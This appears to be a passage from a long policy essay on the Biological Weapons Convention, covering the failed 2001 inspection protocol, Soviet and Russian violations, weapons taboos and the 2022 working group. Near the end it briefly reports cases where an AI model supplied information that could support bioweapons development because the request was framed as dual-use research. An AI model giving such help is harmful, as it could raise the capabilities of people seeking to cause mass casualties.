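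Boris Yeltsin, who took over in January 1992, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts. After more defections, the United States and Britain concluded that work was still going on in September 1992. That month they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to give them access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange this access from 1993 until 1996, when the parties gave up. Bill Clinton appealed repeatedly to Yeltsin, who had lost interest.

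An inspected ban would have been worth more to the West, but Moscow was not offering one, and Washington didn't want inspectors in its own laboratories either. The Russian military would not open its laboratories even after its president had confessed, when the country badly needed Western help, so the Soviet military was hardly likely to open them in 1972. The realistic alternative was no treaty. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union would probably have built much the same programme and the United States would still have had none, but the arsenal revealed by Pasechnik's evidence would have been lawful.

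American and European programmes paid to convert facilities belonging to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work. This gave them access that the Trilateral Statement had not secured, and they could see that the work there was legitimate. The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014, and Leitenberg could not say whether weapons work continued inside them.

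## The attempt to add inspection to the ban and its collapse, 1991–2001

In September 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva for their third five-yearly review conference. By then the American and British governments knew from Pasechnik that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, and the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's germ weapons. Negotiators were also close to finishing a ban on chemical weapons that included inspections, and several governments wanted to start talks on something similar for germ weapons. Kenneth Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, recalls that the United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify the ban. Ward later became deputy head of the American delegation. The conference settled for having government experts study which checks might work.

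The experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures. Governments could apply some from a distance, by taking satellite photographs, reading scientific journals or collecting declarations. For others, inspectors would have to enter facilities to interview staff, audit records, take samples or leave instruments running. For each measure, the experts asked whether it could tell forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost and what secrets it might expose.

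The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was making weapons. They also tested five combinations, such as declarations backed by a visual inspection, and found that some measures worked better together, although their weaknesses could also add up. They concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence through greater transparency. Ward calls this vague and inconclusive. That is fair if the question was whether inspectors could prove a violation, but the experts gave a reasonably clear answer to the lesser question of whether checks would make cheating harder to hide.

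Bill Clinton's administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but was content to seek more openness, which it thought might still deter cheating. In September 1994 a special conference therefore created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty for states that chose to join it. The group's mandate covered compliance measures, confidence-building measures, definitions of terms, and the convention's Article X, in which members promise to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Ward says that Russia insisted on the definitions and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, insisted on Article X.

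The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked the wording still in dispute. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), two of whom had been diplomats at the talks, report in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* that the last version had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets. On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who also chaired this group, replaced the bracketed passages with his own compromises to produce the "composite text".

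### How the composite text would have worked

In *The Composite Protocol Text*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) go through the draft article by article. Within 180 days, each state would have had to declare any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the convention took effect for it, and any defensive programme of the previous ten years. After that, it would have had to make a declaration every April covering biodefence work, laboratories at the highest level of containment, certain work with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants, including makers of vaccines. Laboratories at the next-highest level of containment counted only if they were larger than 100 square metres and had made vaccines or similar products, or had genetically modified a listed agent. A state more than a year late with its first declarations would have lost access to other states' declarations.

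A new international organisation would have checked the declarations, partly by visiting sites. It could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide, including 60 to 90 to sites chosen at random. The stated purpose of the random visits was to increase confidence that a declaration was consistent with activity at the site. The host government would have decided how much the visitors saw. No country would have had more than seven random visits in a year, and each country with declared sites would have had at least two in five years. If a country had 40 sites open to random visits, each would have been visited on average about once every six years at the maximum rate and once a century at the minimum.

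If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation or another state could ask for an explanation, first in writing and then at a meeting. The declaring state could offer a visit to settle the matter. If it did not, the organisation's Executive Council could order one anyway.

Investigations would be for suspected breaches of the convention itself. A "field" investigation would look into an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a "facility" investigation would look into a particular site. The state asking for one would have to submit evidence, and media reports alone would not count. The 51-member Executive Council would then vote under rules that depended on the case.

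| What the request concerned | Rule for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Alleged attack on the requesting state's territory | Proceeds unless three-quarters vote against |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Proceeds unless a majority votes against |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Proceeds unless two-thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Proceeds only if a majority votes for |
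| Suspect facility | Proceeds only if a majority votes for |

The fourth rule would have applied to an American complaint about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. The United States would have needed to win a vote, but the Soviet Union would not have had the veto it held in the Security Council. Investigators would have had to negotiate access on arrival, and the host government would have had the final say. The Soviet Union could still have kept them out of the military plant, but the other parties would have known that it had refused.

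### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The State Department's International Information Programs office published his statement in full as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

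Mahley's main argument was that visits would be too random to deter violations. The United States alone had thousands of sites that could be relevant to the convention, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The draft would cover an almost random selection of them, and visitors would see a random sample of that selection, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons. Chemical weapons were different, he said, because their ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible for biological weapons and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

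Mahley argued that visitors could work out trade secrets from a plant's capacity or layout, and that if a company used its right to withhold information, rivals could present this as a sign of guilt. He added that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and therefore the most to lose.

In the two days before Mahley spoke, over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered his statement point by point. They noted that Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Mahley was counting every site that somebody could misuse, while these surveys covered only the sites that the draft would oblige a state to declare. Both counts may be right, but the difference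 between them meant that a cheat could work unseen at many sites that states did not have to declare. Pearson, Dando and Sims replied that the draft should be compared with the convention alone, which had no mandatory declarations or visits and only patchy voluntary exchanges of information.

They also pointed out that in 1994 Mahley himself had called for mandatory declarations and facility visits as a foundation for "the verification regime". In *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the announcement, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg went further and blamed Washington for much of the weakness it complained of. By her account, American negotiators had insisted on exempting many biodefence sites, banning sampling during visits and letting hosts control access. They had also weakened the purpose of random visits, originally to confirm that declarations were accurate.

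The American argument that inspection would expose business secrets looks weak. Rosenberg notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had joined in 1997, was more intrusive and already covered many of the same plants. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". In 2004 the Washington think tank CSIS published work by industry experts who disputed that effective monitoring must give away trade or defence secrets. The biodefence argument is harder to judge because the government never published its detailed objections, though a list of the germs a country cannot defend against would plainly help an attacker.

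### Transparency or proof

Alan Zelicoff writes in *An Impractical Protocol* that American officials counted the measures as verification only if they were more likely than not to reveal a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. Zelicoff, a scientist who had served on the delegation, says that no other country ever discussed this standard in detail. By 2001, most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of increasing confidence in compliance.

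Rosenberg replied that nobody had ever claimed the protocol would meet such a standard. Mahley had said as much to Congress in 2000, explaining that the United States sought transparency that could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, on how this might work. A state making germ weapons would like to use a commercial plant as cover, since it could then buy equipment openly. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a secret site, where the work would be harder and discovery more damaging.

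This answers the complaint that the protocol could not verify the ban, but Mahley had also denied that it would deter anybody. In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to cheat, a state facing a 20% chance of exposure kept its promise if cheating would gain it less than 15. If visits and declarations raised that chance to 25%, the threshold would rise to 17.5. On these invented figures, a protocol far below the American standard would still deter some states from cheating, but only those that were nearly deterred already.

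The two sets of trials gave opposite results on whether visits help. Rosenberg counts twelve trial visits reported during the talks by countries other than the United States, which all concluded that visits would increase confidence and could be made without revealing secrets. The United States ran mock inspections between 1994 and 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites, using inspectors who were unfamiliar with the sites. Zelicoff reports that only investigations of an alleged attack could settle whether there had been a violation, and that more general visits left inspectors less confident than before that a legal site was complying.

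Kadlec's *First, Do No Harm* describes one such visit, to a vaccine plant in an old police compound next to an explosives bunker. The location needed explaining, and the staff could not answer questions about production because the answers were secret. Kadlec, an American air force doctor who had inspected sites in Iraq, observed that suspicion built up from small ambiguities. The American trials seem to have been more rigorous, but officials withheld the results until late in the talks, so other governments had little chance to examine them. In both sets of trials the hosts were presumably innocent, so the results could show how often visitors wrongly suspect a laboratory but not how often they would detect a real violation.

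Iraq was the only real test of inspection against a state with something to hide. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors could go anywhere without notice and demand any document. Kadlec says they used all 21 measures on the VEREX list over seven years, yet Iraq did not admit to having any offensive germ weapons for the first four years. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and said Iraq had tried to keep its programme going under inspection. Rosenberg drew a more hopeful lesson, that the inspectors were good at noticing when a site did not fit its stated purpose, though proof was harder to get. Both accounts may be true. But these inspectors had powers that came from Iraq's military defeat, whereas visitors under the composite text would have seen only what their hosts allowed.

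### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that the United States only ended talks that were already doomed. Russia, which he suspected of continuing the Soviet programme, wanted to define more than a dozen of the convention's terms and to presume a laboratory innocent if it held less than set quantities of germs. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors such as Pasechnik. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against Western controls on exports of biological equipment. Tóth's text gave these states little of what they wanted, and any of them could block it because the group worked by consensus. On 4 May 2001 seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the rolling text with all its brackets.

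Other evidence suggests that a deal was closer than this. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the same spring session ended "with applause and some sense of accomplishment". If the count of more than 50 supporters in July is right, some of the seven had probably changed their minds by then. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that an official in Geneva told them the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. Ward himself notes that hard-line states also attacked the chairman's drafts of the chemical weapons ban and the nuclear test ban, won concessions and then let the treaties through, but he thought the opposition in 2001 was broader and more intense.

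Governments that backed the text as the basis for a decision had not agreed to sign it, and they risked nothing by supporting it once they expected Washington to refuse. Revill and colleagues say that other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent. Rosenberg suspected that the states with objections were hiding behind the United States. Because Washington moved first, those states never had to show whether they would have accepted the text, so Ward's reading is a guess, as mine would be.

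American politics had also weakened the talks. Ward describes a government split between officials who wanted to copy the inspections used for chemical weapons and others who thought the comparison was false. Mahley wrote years later, in reflections quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), that the protocol had never been a priority for senior political leaders in the executive branch. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the text too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

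### The Fifth Review Conference

The parties met again on 19 November 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax were sent through the American post. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reproduces much of the speech by John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control. Bolton accused Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, among others, of pursuing germ weapons, and said the protocol would have stopped none of them. He proposed instead measures that governments could take largely by themselves, such as making violations a crime under national law, along with a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks.

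Pearson and colleagues asked why Washington had not used the convention's procedures against the states it accused. Cuba had used them in 1997, when it obtained a formal consultation under Article V over its complaint against the United States. A journalist in Geneva asked Bolton the same question several times and got no answer. Even a government willing to make its accusations in public evidently showed the reluctance that Iklé had predicted in 1961.

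On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that no other country agreed and that European diplomats said they had received no warning. The United States maintained that a dispute over how to describe non-compliance had already blocked agreement. The conference broke off for almost a year. When it resumed in November 2002, the parties left the mandate in place but did not use it, and agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and codes of conduct for scientists. Meier notes in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that this was the first review conference to end without a final declaration.

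### Whether weak inspection is worse than none

Bolton told the conference that the protocol would have given cheats a "stamp of approval" while "lulling us into a false sense of security". This applies the earlier argument about false assurance to inspection. With a bare promise, everyone at least knows that nobody is checking, whereas a clean inspection report looks like evidence of compliance.

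The strength of a clean inspection report as evidence depends on how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is making germ weapons, and that visits would expose one cheat in ten and never cast doubt on an honest state. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is cheating is still about 28%. A government that understands this loses only the cost of the visits. A clean report does harm if the government takes it as proof that the rival is complying. The United States was unlikely to make that mistake, because it had just explained at length why the visits would find nothing.

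The claim that visits would lull governments is also hard to reconcile with the American trials, in which visits made inspectors more suspicious. Both complaints can be true only if honest countries receive most of the visits and suspicion, while cheats hide their work at undeclared sites and keep a clean record. Mahley expected roughly this. Pearson and colleagues thought cheats would be more likely to stay out of the protocol, since joining would raise their risk of exposure. Staying out would then have been a warning sign, though a weak one if the United States had also stayed out.

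The more practical danger was that states would use a clean record to demand access to biological equipment. Iran was already arguing that no party in good standing should face export controls on it. Ward feared that if an investigation found nothing conclusive, the suspect would say it had proved its innocence and was entitled to buy what it liked. Kadlec made a similar point about legal and political cover. A clean report does this harm even if no intelligence agency believes it, because it makes a refusal to sell harder to defend. But as Rosenberg pointed out, the composite text contained only guidelines on exports and left each state to decide how to apply them. The danger therefore lay mainly in the concessions Iran and its allies might still win.

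Independent experts who favoured the protocol also found the choice difficult. In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther called it "an uncomfortably close question" whether the text would do more good than harm. They thought it would help honest states show that they were honest but had little chance of catching a competent cheat. They also thought the exempted biodefence sites would attract suspicion. They supported the protocol on condition that the parties strengthened the rules fairly soon.

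### Signing first and adding verification later

That condition rested on an old hope that states could agree on a ban they couldn't yet verify and add the checks when techniques or politics improved. Kadlec says the convention's drafters planned this, deliberately putting off verification so that later review conferences could take it up as science advanced. The American papers from 1969 to 1971 show less foresight, since officials were settling for the only system they could get.

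Whatever its drafters intended, the convention gave its parties a forum for trying to add inspection. The review conferences produced a voluntary exchange of information in 1986, an expanded version in 1991, and then VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group. But the parties did not have a complete draft until 29 years after signature, and that draft failed.

The protocol was hard to negotiate partly because the ban was already in force without it. In 1972 a government could have refused to sign unless others accepted inspectors. By the 1990s every party already had the others' promises, and a state that disliked inspection could reject it without losing them. States that wanted inspection therefore had to offer something else in exchange, and Russia and the non-aligned countries each had demands. Reopening the bargain also put the original ban at risk, because Russia's definitions could have narrowed it.

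Inspection also became harder over time, as biotechnology spread to thousands more laboratories and companies acquired valuable secrets to protect. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, who had worked on the inspections in Iraq, on why the chemical industry had accepted the chemical weapons treaty. He said that industry felt some "historical guilt" about its part in such weapons, while the biological industry felt none.

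The negotiators of the chemical weapons ban held out for inspection and got it, but the treaty opened for signature only in 1993, and for the two decades after 1972 states could lawfully stockpile nerve gas. Insisting on the same terms for biological weapons might have taken as long or longer, and the Soviet programme would have been legal the whole time. The biological case is only one test, and a different American president might have changed the result. Still, it suggests that a government should sign an unverifiable agreement only if it is worth having without verification, which may never be added. According to CBW Events (2026), a working group with verification on its agenda was still revising a draft decision at its eighth session.

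## The biological weapons ban without inspection since 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has operated without inspections since 1975, and talks on a protocol to add them collapsed in 2001. The convention had about 145 parties at the time. It now has 189, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). No party has ever withdrawn. As of December 2025, Egypt and Syria had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had done neither, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

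Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that germ weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and that the treaty had a major part in this. The weapons fairly clearly stayed rare, but it is much harder to establish that the treaty was the reason, because outsiders cannot tell a state that never wanted germ weapons from one that the treaty restrained.

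### Returns, suspicions and findings

The only information the parties are supposed to give each other regularly is a yearly confidence-building return on matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks. In most years before 2020 fewer than half of them sent one. Somewhat more than half have done so recently, but nobody checks the contents. The convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four staff, whereas the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban has about 500. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed increasing the unit's staff to seven and temporarily letting states that struggle with the forms send partial returns.

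The returns are poor evidence of who is cheating. A small country may not file one because it has nobody to fill in the form, and a violator has a strong incentive to file on time. The Soviet Union took part from the start in 1987, when its secret biological weapons programme was near its peak.

Estimates of the number of biological weapons programmes are rough. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the American think tank NTI, cites the most comprehensive unclassified study, which found that 44 countries had been suspected of having a programme since 1915. Of these, 23 had one or probably had one, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the convention.

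In 1989 William Webster, the director of the CIA, told Congress that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. In its yearly compliance reports from 2021 to 2024, the US State Department found that two countries, Russia and North Korea, had offensive programmes in breach of the treaty. It also raised doubts about work in China and Iran but made no such finding against them. The two counts are not really comparable, because Webster was describing suspicions and the State Department was announcing formal findings. Neither Russia nor North Korea has admitted the alleged breach, and the Soviet case suggests that proof could take more than a decade to emerge.

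If the study is right, about two in five of the countries that came under suspicion were innocent. The best-known mistakes since 2001 have been false alarms, although sceptics of unverifiable agreements worry mostly about false assurance. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had revived its biological weapons programme. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s. International inspectors had worked in Iraq until days before the invasion and found no biological weapons, but the US government did not consider this conclusive.

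### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. An American programme had helped Ukraine secure dangerous germs and improve its public health laboratories since 2005, so Russia could point to actual laboratories and American funding. In March, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the Russian campaign disinformation.

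Russia took its charge through both of the convention's procedures. It first asked for a formal consultation under Article V, which only Cuba had done before, and the parties met in Geneva in September 2022. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, but the parties did not agree on what the answers showed. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, the first time any state had done so, and proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

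The procedures did at least stop a complaint that almost nobody believed, but they did not clear the United States and Ukraine, and Russia did not drop the subject. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing for a new confidence-building measure on military laboratories abroad. Under the inspection protocol that failed in 2001, Russia would also have had to win a vote, and would probably have lost it. But the United States and Ukraine could have offered inspectors a visit under agreed rules, and rejecting the result would have embarrassed Russia more than a vote in New York.

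The episode is poor evidence of how the procedures would handle a true complaint, particularly one against a state with a veto. It does show that the accusation carries some weight, because Russia chose to allege germ weapons in the expectation that foreigners would find them disgraceful. A government can therefore exploit the stigma without obeying the norm behind it.

### How stigma is supposed to restrain a government

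Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why poison gas became disreputable when high explosive, which also kills horribly, did not. Part of his answer is that delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before any army had a useful one. They seemed to be giving up little, but the ban gave later critics a rule to cite. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), used American records to explain why no president has used nuclear weapons since 1945. She found that public opinion, foreign opinion and officials' own scruples influenced decisions even in wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons.

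Their reasoning can be extended to biological weapons. A government that wants a stigmatised weapon has to lie about it, and Price treats such lies as evidence of the norm, since governments have less need to hide what nobody condemns. Lying about the weapon also makes it less useful, as it did in the Soviet case.

Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that making them depends on practical skills that people learn by working together and that written protocols only partly convey. A covert programme splits its staff into compartments, so its scientists cannot easily learn from one another or from colleagues abroad. If she is right, a ban that drives a programme into secrecy can slow its work and make its weapons worse, even without inspections.

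Some scientists may refuse to take part, and others may talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected in 1989. This is a real risk for a violator, but it does not reliably prevent violations. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom believed that the Americans were doing the same. States have tried to strengthen scientists' scruples with codes of conduct, but these have been drawn into other disputes. In August 2026 the United States wanted to remove any mention of the Tianjin guidelines from a draft report. The guidelines are a model code for scientists, named after a Chinese city. China replied that it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would not accept anything weaker.

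Domestic law gives some support to officials who have scruples about biological weapons. Article IV of the convention requires each party to prohibit the banned activities on its own territory, and the United States made them a crime in 1990. Such laws give officials a reason to refuse an illegal order and legislatures a reason to hold hearings if they discover one, although a prosecutor is unlikely to pursue a programme that the head of government has ordered. These checks are presumably stronger in democracies than in dictatorships, which is the asymmetry that sceptics complain of.

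The last step, condemnation by other states, has the weakest record. In the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Amanda Moodie Muldowney observes that naming a violator harms the victim and other governments as well as the violator, and she expects a system with real penalties to take a long time to build. US behaviour supports her view. Every year from 2021 to 2024, the United States declared that Russia and North Korea were breaking the treaty, but it did not use the complaint procedures against either country in that period.

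Michelle Bentley argues in the same collection that policymakers have largely ignored the taboo and should write it into formal policy. Yet the best research on weapons taboos is about their use, not their possession. Armies kept large stocks of gas through the Cold War while the stigma on using it grew, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. The germ weapons ban is meant to make possession itself disgraceful, and Price's and Tannenwald's cases offer little evidence on whether that works when possession is secret.

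Even the taboo on using a weapon may weaken when the weapon looks more useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. The survey covered members of the public, and presidents might choose differently.

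### Weapons that may not be worth the trouble

The main rival explanation for restraint is that germ weapons have little military use. Nathan Paxton, writing in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* in September 2026, grants that they could be devastating and cheap but calls them unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. American officials said much the same in 1969, before the treaty existed. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, make the strongest version of the case, arguing that germs altered to cause pandemics have no military value because they would spread to the attacker's own people and allies.

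That argument does not cover agents such as anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also in the collection, list several reasons why a state might still want germ weapons. It might want to attack a rival's economy in a way it could plausibly deny, want a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons, or suspect that a rival has germ weapons. A government department might also keep a programme going for its own purposes, whatever the political leaders want. Such ambitions contributed a good deal to the expansion of the Soviet programme in the 1970s.

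Germ weapons are also hard to make well. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried several times in the 1990s to mount large biological attacks and failed each time, though it killed people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. The cult cared nothing for treaties or world opinion, so its failures with germs are fairly clean evidence that difficulty alone can stop a determined group. Difficulty is probably less of an obstacle for states, which have more people, more time and better laboratories.

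This barrier may be getting lower. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the convention's current working group, opened its August 2026 session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In September, NTI reports, Anthropic published its first documented incidents of people misusing its AI models in ways that could support bioweapons development, and Google described one attempt to produce a guide. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model supplied information because the research was dual-use and explicitly about weakening a germ. Such help probably matters more to amateurs than to governments that already employ microbiologists. Still, if difficulty has kept some weaker states from developing biological weapons, their restraint is less secure than it was.

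The chemical weapons ban, unlike the biological one, provides for inspections. Syria joined it in 2013 under international pressure and admitted inspectors, but the inspectorate's investigators later found Syria's air force responsible for gas attacks in 2017 and 2018. No one has confirmed that a state used biological weapons in the same period. If inspection mattered most, the confirmed attacks should have been biological rather than chemical. Gas was useful to the Syrian army because it works quickly on people sheltering in cellars, whereas germs would have taken days. This suggests that military usefulness matters more than inspection, although the comparison is imperfect because a small biological attack might pass for a natural outbreak.

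Stigma and difficulty partly overlap as explanations. Some of the difficulty that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes comes from secrecy, which states need largely because the weapons are illegal. An army that can't train openly with a weapon will also tend to rate it as less useful. Some of what looks like an alternative explanation to the treaty may therefore be an effect of it.

### Whether the treaty restrains or merely selects

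Suppose 20 of 100 states want biological weapons. The other 80 all join a ban, as do 10 of the 20, and no state changes its plans. Then 10 of the 90 members (11%) arm, compared with all 10 non-members. The ban has changed nothing in this invented case, but an analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that it works very well.

Beth Simmons found that states that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade were less likely to impose such restrictions than states that did not. Jana von Stein studied the same rule in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using a statistical method that allowed for unobserved reasons for joining, and found that the promise itself did little to restrain states. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by matching states that had accepted the rule with similar states that had not, and still found an effect.

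That debate was about a rule for which there were yearly public data on compliance. The germ weapons ban is much harder to study this way, because nearly every state has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison, and compliance is secret. The ban may also be poor at screening out states that intend to cheat. Inspections would give those states a reason to stay out, but without inspections they can sign at no risk, so signing gives other states little evidence that a country will comply.

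George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a different difficulty in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). States may comply with treaties mainly because the treaties require little of them. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states are more tempted to cheat on them.

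The germ weapons ban required almost no change from the United States, which had already renounced the weapons, or from the many countries that had never considered them. The Soviet Union, which had to give up a great deal to comply, violated it. South Africa ratified the convention in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981. Iraq signed in 1972, built germ weapons, and ratified only after its defeat in 1991. On this record, the ban failed where it mattered most. But this list is biased toward failures, because a violation leaves evidence, while a government that considered a programme and dropped the idea may leave none.

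In the earlier inequality, p × C + N > G, stigma raises the penalty for exposure (C) and the internal penalty for breaking a promise (N). Technical difficulty and low usefulness reduce the gain from cheating (G). An outsider who sees a state comply can infer only that the left side is larger, not which terms made it so.

The most direct evidence that the treaty works would be a record of a government that wanted the weapon but held back because of the rule. Tannenwald found something close to this for nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using them, which suggests that the taboo constrained them. The best-documented decisions on germ weapons don't provide similar evidence, because Nixon acted before the treaty existed and Soviet leaders went ahead in spite of it. Most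 other programmes ended before their owners joined, which suggests that the treaty attracted governments that had already given up the weapons, but a government may also close a programme in order to join. To tell which explanation is right, historians would need records explaining why the smaller programmes closed.

Evidence also comes from cases where a banned weapon suddenly becomes more useful. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on states' own reports. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all alarmed by Russia, announced that they would leave it. They gave formal notice before returning to mines, so the treaty had apparently restrained them until the danger grew. The biological weapons ban also allows a party to leave, on three months' notice, but none has given it. Stigma could be the reason, since leaving would amount to a confession. The weapons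 may also still not be worth having, or a state that wants them may find it easier to stay in and cheat.

If better biotechnology makes germ weapons easier to produce and control, and well-informed governments still find no new programmes, the case that stigma holds states back will be stronger than it is now. The weapons' low usefulness probably explains most of the restraint since 2001. The treaty also seems likely to have put off some states with only a mild interest by adding risk and inconvenience, though nobody can say how many.

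### The working group of 2022 and the American AI proposal

The Ninth BWC Review Conference (2022) gave the parties their first forum since 2001 for serious discussion of verification. Its Italian president, Leonardo Bencini, later said in a speech transcribed by the United Nations that its main achievement was "to break a 21-year-old deadlock". The conference set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty under seven headings, one of which was compliance and verification. The group was to consider "possible legally-binding measures", decide everything by consensus, and finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The conference did not change the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, whose talks failed in 2001, so that group still formally exists.

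Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the group as divided between a traditional treaty with mandatory inspections and a more flexible system that states could opt into. For years, the United States had answered calls for binding verification with what Fluegel calls tepid and ambiguous statements. So delegates were surprised when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant".

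The passage on germ weapons took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a long-time observer's account, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published any explanation of the passage, and that the United States submitted no working paper on it to the working group's December meeting. It also repeats a rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. The day after the speech, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

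On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from three other departments. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", and did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. The speakers avoided a campaigner's question about how anyone would show that such a system worked.

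On the eve of its August 2026 session, the working group had received only one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The American interventions that CBW Events recorded that week were about funding, the Tianjin guidelines and whether verification should be legally binding. The proposal now seems to be only a list of useful office tools.

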